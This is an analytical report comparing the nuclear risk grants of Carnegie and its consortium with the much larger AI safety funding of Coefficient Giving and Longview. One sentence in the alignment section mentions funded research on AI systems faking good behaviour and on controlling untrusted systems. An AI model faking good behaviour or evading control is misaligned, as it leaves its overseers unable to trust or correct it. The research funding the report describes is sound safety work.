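Carnegie had pledged at most 39 percent of the consortium's money but provided 55 percent of the first round. Founders Pledge contributed very little and appears as a backer of only one project, by the mediation group Inter Mediate, for which Carnegie paid $400,000 of the $440,000 total. Other members may spend more in later rounds, but so far the consortium depends on Carnegie more than its list of members suggests.

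Co-funding worked as intended for eleven of the twelve projects, which each had more than one backer. Carnegie alone funded the twelfth, giving the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground $450,000 to simulate how nuclear crises escalate.

The $8.2 million that Carnegie announced that day included about $3.0 million for the eight consortium projects. Adding the $8.2 million to the consortium's $5.4 million would therefore count that $3.0 million twice. The other $5.2 million went to twelve grantees that Carnegie had chosen on its own. Of this, $2.4 million is core or general support, which pays for an organisation or programme as a whole, while the database lists consortium grants as "one time" funding for particular projects.

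### The second call

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, joined the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in early 2026. In *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), the foundation describes itself as a funder for the second call but does not name an amount.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) opened on 2 April 2026 and closed on 29 May. It offered small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 for up to two years, partly to test new ideas, and large grants of up to $1 million for up to three years. The three-year term should help, since two years had proved too short for much of the research in MacArthur's capstone. The consortium expected to announce its decisions in late fall or winter 2026.

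The rules are also stricter about results. Applicants must name the people they want to influence, explain what those people will do differently, and show how this would reduce nuclear risk. The consortium gives low priority to general awareness campaigns, publications with no plan for their use, and meetings with no specified outcome.

This is a reasonable answer to MacArthur's complaint that it couldn't connect its grants to its goals. It could also shut out useful work, such as the unofficial US–Russian meetings that MacArthur funded, whose effect on government decisions was hard to show. Applicants who admitted this difficulty would struggle under the new rules, while those who confidently promised results might do well even if their promises were unrealistic. Carnegie still funds some dialogues outside the consortium, including $350,000 for US–Russian talks run by the National Academy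 of Sciences.

James McKeon, a Carnegie programme officer, told Axios that every day without nuclear use could count as a success, but that Carnegie wanted to be more specific. Krepon had offered MacArthur much the same standard, without adding that it should be more specific.

### Does the new money replace MacArthur's?

The latest field-wide total is for 2021. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, reproduces yearly figures from the Peace and Security Funding Map, an online database from the organisations that produce the Index.

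| Year | Funding Map | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million | not given |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | $48.1 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | $51.9 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | not given |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | not given |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | not given |

The Map's totals for 2017 and 2018 are far higher than the Index's, so the two series should not be mixed. The Map's 2018 total is close to the $81 million in MacArthur's evaluation, which suggests the evaluators used a similarly broad count.

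On the Map's figures, funding fell by two thirds between 2018 and 2021. Part of this drop is due to timing, because 2018 was an exceptional year for multi-year awards. The 2021 figure is also probably too low. The question was written around 2022, before every funder had reported, and an early count of 2018 had missed well over a quarter of that year's nuclear money. *nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, cites the Map for the claim that nuclear issues received less than 1 percent of the previous year's peace and security funding. If that year was 2021, all peace and security grants would have totaled more than $2.7 billion, seven times the Index's total for 2018, so the percentage is best ignored.

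For later years, the only option is to compare the new money with the roughly $15 million a year that MacArthur used to give. The consortium's $10.2 million pledge, spread over two years, is $5.1 million a year, or about a third of the loss. This estimate is generous because it treats every dollar as additional, even though Carnegie, Longview and Founders Pledge already funded nuclear work and might have spent some of this money on it anyway. Without Carnegie's $4 million, the pledge is $3.1 million a year, about a fifth of the loss.

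Carnegie's own grants could close the gap only if they had totaled roughly $10 million more each year since MacArthur left than they did before. That annual increase would exceed the entire December 2025 round. Carnegie's accounts and announcements show no sign of an increase that large. Ploughshares cut its grants by $1.3 million between its 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, which offsets a good part of what the consortium adds.

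The replacement money is also less flexible. The largest part of MacArthur's capstone was flexible support, whereas the consortium pays for new or expanded projects and allows at most 15 percent for overheads. A group that used MacArthur's grants to pay for its office and permanent staff can therefore recover only a small part of those costs from the consortium.

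## How Carnegie's technology-security giving compares with AI-focused funders

Carnegie has funded work on new technology and nuclear weapons since at least 2015, when it gave $3 million to six programmes on the subject. Carnegie's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) lists seven grants of up to $500,000 on how artificial intelligence, cyber tools, space systems and quantum technology affect nuclear risk. After inflation, the 2025 grants were worth less in total than the 2015 ones.

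Carnegie chose the seven through an open call in January 2025. Applicants had to propose research on how technology changes deterrence, how it could make crises more or less dangerous, or how it could help or hinder future arms agreements. The research organisation RAND, for example, is working with the Atlantic Council to study whether new technology could strengthen deterrence without a large nuclear build-up.

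### What the projects do

The Federation of American Scientists received $500,000 to study threats to mobile launchers, the trucks and submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Countries rely on these launchers because an enemy can't easily find them all. If AI and better sensors made them easy to track, a government might fear losing its missiles in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. The Arms Control Association also received $500,000, to write practical safety recommendations for using AI in nuclear operations.

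In January 2026 Carnegie added $400,000 for the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which teaches nuclear policy specialists about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit, runs it. *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (Mishra 2026) describes the first group's five days in the San Francisco Bay Area that July. It is too early to know whether the participants will use what they learned.

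Two more of the January grants concern nuclear weapons in space. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from putting them in orbit, but the ban is weak if nobody can check compliance. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology is using $400,000 from Carnegie to study whether new technology could confirm or rule out a warhead on a satellite. The Council on Strategic Risks received $350,000 for international talks on strengthening the ban. A related project from the October round, at the University of Texas at Austin, models the economic and social damage a nuclear explosion in space would cause.

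Search for Common Ground's $450,000 crisis simulation uses AI as a tool. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, it will combine computer models of societies with many interacting AI agents to test ways of calming a crisis. The results will be hard to validate because there have been few real nuclear crises to compare them with.

These four January grants total $1.6 million, about a fifth of the $8.2 million round. Adding the October grants brings the total to $4.8 million, divided as follows.

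| Subject | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging technology in general | 4 | $2.00 million |
| Space | 4 | $1.46 million |
| AI, including the crisis simulation | 3 | $1.35 million |

No grant has cyber or quantum technology as its sole stated subject, although the call invited both. The table leaves out a grant that Secure World Foundation (2025) announced without giving the amount. The grant pays for a week-long course on space for 15 to 20 young nuclear specialists and two years of talks among nuclear experts, space experts and satellite companies.

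### How much the AI funders give

Coefficient Giving's AI programme is far larger than Carnegie's technology-security giving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures cover technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people and supporting the organisations they work for.

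It is unclear whether they also include all of Coefficient's policy grants. Its earlier programme, described in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, counted law, international governance and the policies of AI companies as AI work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, adds up published grants from two of Coefficient's funds and gets about $400 million for 2025. The two totals are so close that using one or the other hardly affects a comparison with Carnegie.

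Longview's AI giving is harder to establish. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts it at $60 million for 2025, but that figure comes from a staff member's total for everything Longview directed, including nuclear grants. The most reliable AI-only figure is in Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, which reports $11.1 million paid to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. That excludes money donors gave directly on Longview's advice, so Longview's AI total for 2025 was probably between the two figures.

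The bulletin estimates $350 million for 2026 by doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The estimate is rough, because a few very large gifts could explain the rise and might not recur in the second half of the year.

Longview Philanthropy defines AI work broadly. Staff profiles on its *About* page mention US policy, preventing the theft of advanced AI systems, verifying how companies and countries use computing power, and the question of whether AI systems could have interests of their own ("digital minds").

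| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | at least $4.8 million | not published | Grants on technology and nuclear risk |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview | about $60 million | about $350 million, an outside estimate | All subjects, including nuclear weapons |

The Carnegie figure counts each grant at full value in the year of approval, and includes every grant in the October and January rounds whose stated purpose involves AI, space or emerging technology. The January grants count toward 2025 because Carnegie's board approved them in December 2025. By this count, Coefficient committed 73 times as much to AI in 2025 as Carnegie did to technology and nuclear risk, and at its 2026 pace Coefficient commits $4.8 million in less than two days. The count probably misses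 some Carnegie grants, but even if Carnegie's true total were three times as high, the 2025 ratio would be 24 to 1.

The gap is wider for AI alone. Only two of Carnegie's grants, worth $900,000, are specifically about the risks of AI in nuclear policy. Coefficient's 2025 total is 390 times that amount.

### Why Carnegie's grants are not alignment funding

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Coefficient funds alignment research directly. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. It is also giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how AI systems might fake good behaviour and how to control systems that nobody can fully trust.

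Carnegie's projects deal with a danger that would remain even if alignment were solved. Suppose an army has an AI system that finds enemy missile launchers accurately and does exactly what its operators want. The system still gives the enemy a reason to fire first. To reduce that danger, the two governments would need an agreement or missiles that are harder to find.

The Arms Control Association's project comes closest to the work AI-focused funders support, and one of its partners is the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. A system that gives officers false warnings is a problem for both nuclear policy and AI safety. But the project will produce recommendations for nuclear operations, not research on how to build trustworthy AI. Counting it as alignment funding would overstate Carnegie's contribution to AI safety and understate its contribution to nuclear policy.

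### How the funders choose

Carnegie chooses a subject and then looks for good work within it, whereas Longview Philanthropy first asks which problems deserve money at all. Longview's *Grantmaking* describes a search for problems that are large, neglected and open to quick progress. Staff then investigate each proposal in two stages, asking what would happen without the grant, how cost-effective it is and why it might fail. They recommend a grant to donors only if at least two of them think it exceptional. Longview also accepts that many grants may achieve little if a few achieve a great deal, an approach it calls "hits-based giving".

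| | Carnegie | Coefficient Giving | Longview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Technology worsening a crisis between nuclear states | Harm from advanced AI itself | Harm from advanced AI and, in a separate programme, nuclear war |
| Source of money | Endowment | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Usual way of finding grants | Open calls and its own choice of grantees | Staff research, with some open calls | Staff investigation, then recommendation to donors |
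| Average size | $437,000 per technology grant | About $1.8 million per AI grant in 2025 | About $617,000 per organisation from its AI fund |
| Typical grantee | Think tank or university | AI research or training organisation | AI policy or research organisation |

Coefficient's average comes from the bulletin's count of 226 grants. A few very large awards raise it, so the typical grant is smaller.

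The funders also differ in speed. Carnegie announced its October 2025 awards nine months after its call for proposals. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. That grant was twice the total of all the Carnegie technology grants counted here. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

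Fast decisions suit a field that changes quickly, but they favour people the grantmakers already know or can quickly check. An open call gives applicants they don't know a better chance. Through its open call, Carnegie funded the Rhode Island School of Design, an art and design college, to study how technology affects leaders' decisions in a nuclear crisis. An AI funder searching through its own contacts would be unlikely to find this grantee.

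Carnegie is also the easiest of the three to check, because it publishes the amount and purpose of its grants, so an outsider can add up its $4.8 million grant by grant. Coefficient has a public list too, but keeps some grants private. Longview discloses the least, and outsiders can't add up its $60 million in the same way. It explains in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that reports on its private funds go only to donors, partly so that it can support confidential or unusually risky projects. Longview did report publicly on its Emerging Challenges Fund, to which 2,171 people gave $1.5 million in 2025, but it announces in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that the fund is closing.

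### Where the two sides meet

Longview is the main link between nuclear and AI funders. It belongs to Carnegie's consortium, and one priority of its nuclear fund is how AI-enabled targeting, space systems and missile defence affect deterrence. Gentzel, who helps manage the fund, previously did policy research at OpenAI. According to Carnegie's lists of backers, Longview helped pay for both January projects on weapons in orbit. Carnegie also gave the Foreign Policy Research Institute $320,000 for work with commercial space companies, and Longview, PAX sapiens and other funders later gave it $275,000 to model nuclear escalation in space.

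Coefficient supports some of this indirectly. Open Philanthropy records a general support grant of about $16 million to Longview in October 2024, which could help pay for Longview's nuclear work. The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs Carnegie's accelerator, is also on a list of AI grants from Open Philanthropy.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative thanks both Carnegie and Coefficient for their support and is a partner in the Texas project on explosions in space. It also works on biological threats, one of Coefficient's main interests, so Coefficient's support may not be for nuclear work.

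Even funders that support both fields are leaning towards AI. Longview began 2026 with six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones. Its AI programme now lists ten people, and its nuclear programme still has four. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports more than $1 million for AI projects in six months. That compares with at most $40,000 in the consortium's first round, although Founders Pledge can also fund nuclear work elsewhere.

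### MacArthur's AI grants

MacArthur now funds AI too, but with different aims from Coefficient's. In October 2025 it joined nine other foundations in Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* doesn't give MacArthur's share. The coalition's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026.

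The members make their own grants in agreed areas and also contribute to a common fund. One of these areas is security, but the coalition's examples of it are driverless cars and automated loan decisions. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the common fund's first awards, most of them $500,000, to groups working on subjects such as workers' rights, journalism and education. In September, Humanity AI (2026) announced a $10 million open call that covers education, work and culture but not security.

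MacArthur's own grants come closer to Carnegie's subject. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* includes $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on AI and national security, and $1 million for New America, partly for international dialogue on AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes national security as a subject to explore, but the programme mainly supports the auditing and regulation of AI. The programme prefers to give flexible support but doesn't accept unsolicited proposals, so a former nuclear grantee can't apply without an invitation.

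MacArthur also has a new Big Bet on AI, focused on jobs and on young people in Chicago. The foundation is unlikely to return to its old nuclear programme, since its *New Work* rules out reviving strategies that have ended. A group working on AI in nuclear crises might still interest MacArthur, but would probably have to present itself as an AI organisation.

### Should AI funders pay for more nuclear work?

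Replacing MacArthur's roughly $15 million a year would cost only 1.5 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. An extra dollar tends to do more good in a field that is short of money, provided the work is equally important. Coefficient's AI giving has grown about sixfold in two years, while nuclear funders turn away most of the promising proposals they receive.

Coefficient adds to this case, perhaps unintentionally, by naming staff time as the main limit on its work. A funder with more money than its staff have time to grant could pass some of it to people who already know another field. Longview's nuclear team could use the money without taking up much of Coefficient's time.

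Coefficient would reply that the problems it funds are more urgent. It thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and that organisations need money now because they take time to hire and grow. It expects to reject even good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. It has increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. Longview argues that thousands of people could already make dangerous pathogens, whereas only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

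Another argument for funding AI and biosecurity is that a donor can pay for a safety experiment or a faster way to make vaccines and get something useful even if no government takes an interest. Most nuclear grants work only if they influence a government, and MacArthur's evaluators found little sign that its grants had done so on the scale it wanted. Grants for AI policy have the same serious disadvantage, but Coefficient and Longview still make them.

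AI funders have good reasons to spend most of their money on AI and biosecurity. But the best unfunded nuclear project may still be at least as good as the weakest AI project in a billion-dollar programme, and Coefficient offers no estimate that compares the two. The case for funding nuclear projects is strongest for work on AI in nuclear weapons systems, which a funder worried about catastrophic uses of AI could support without changing its priorities. An extra $5 million a year would double the technology giving counted here for Carnegie and equal half a percent of Coefficient's expected AI commitments for 2026.
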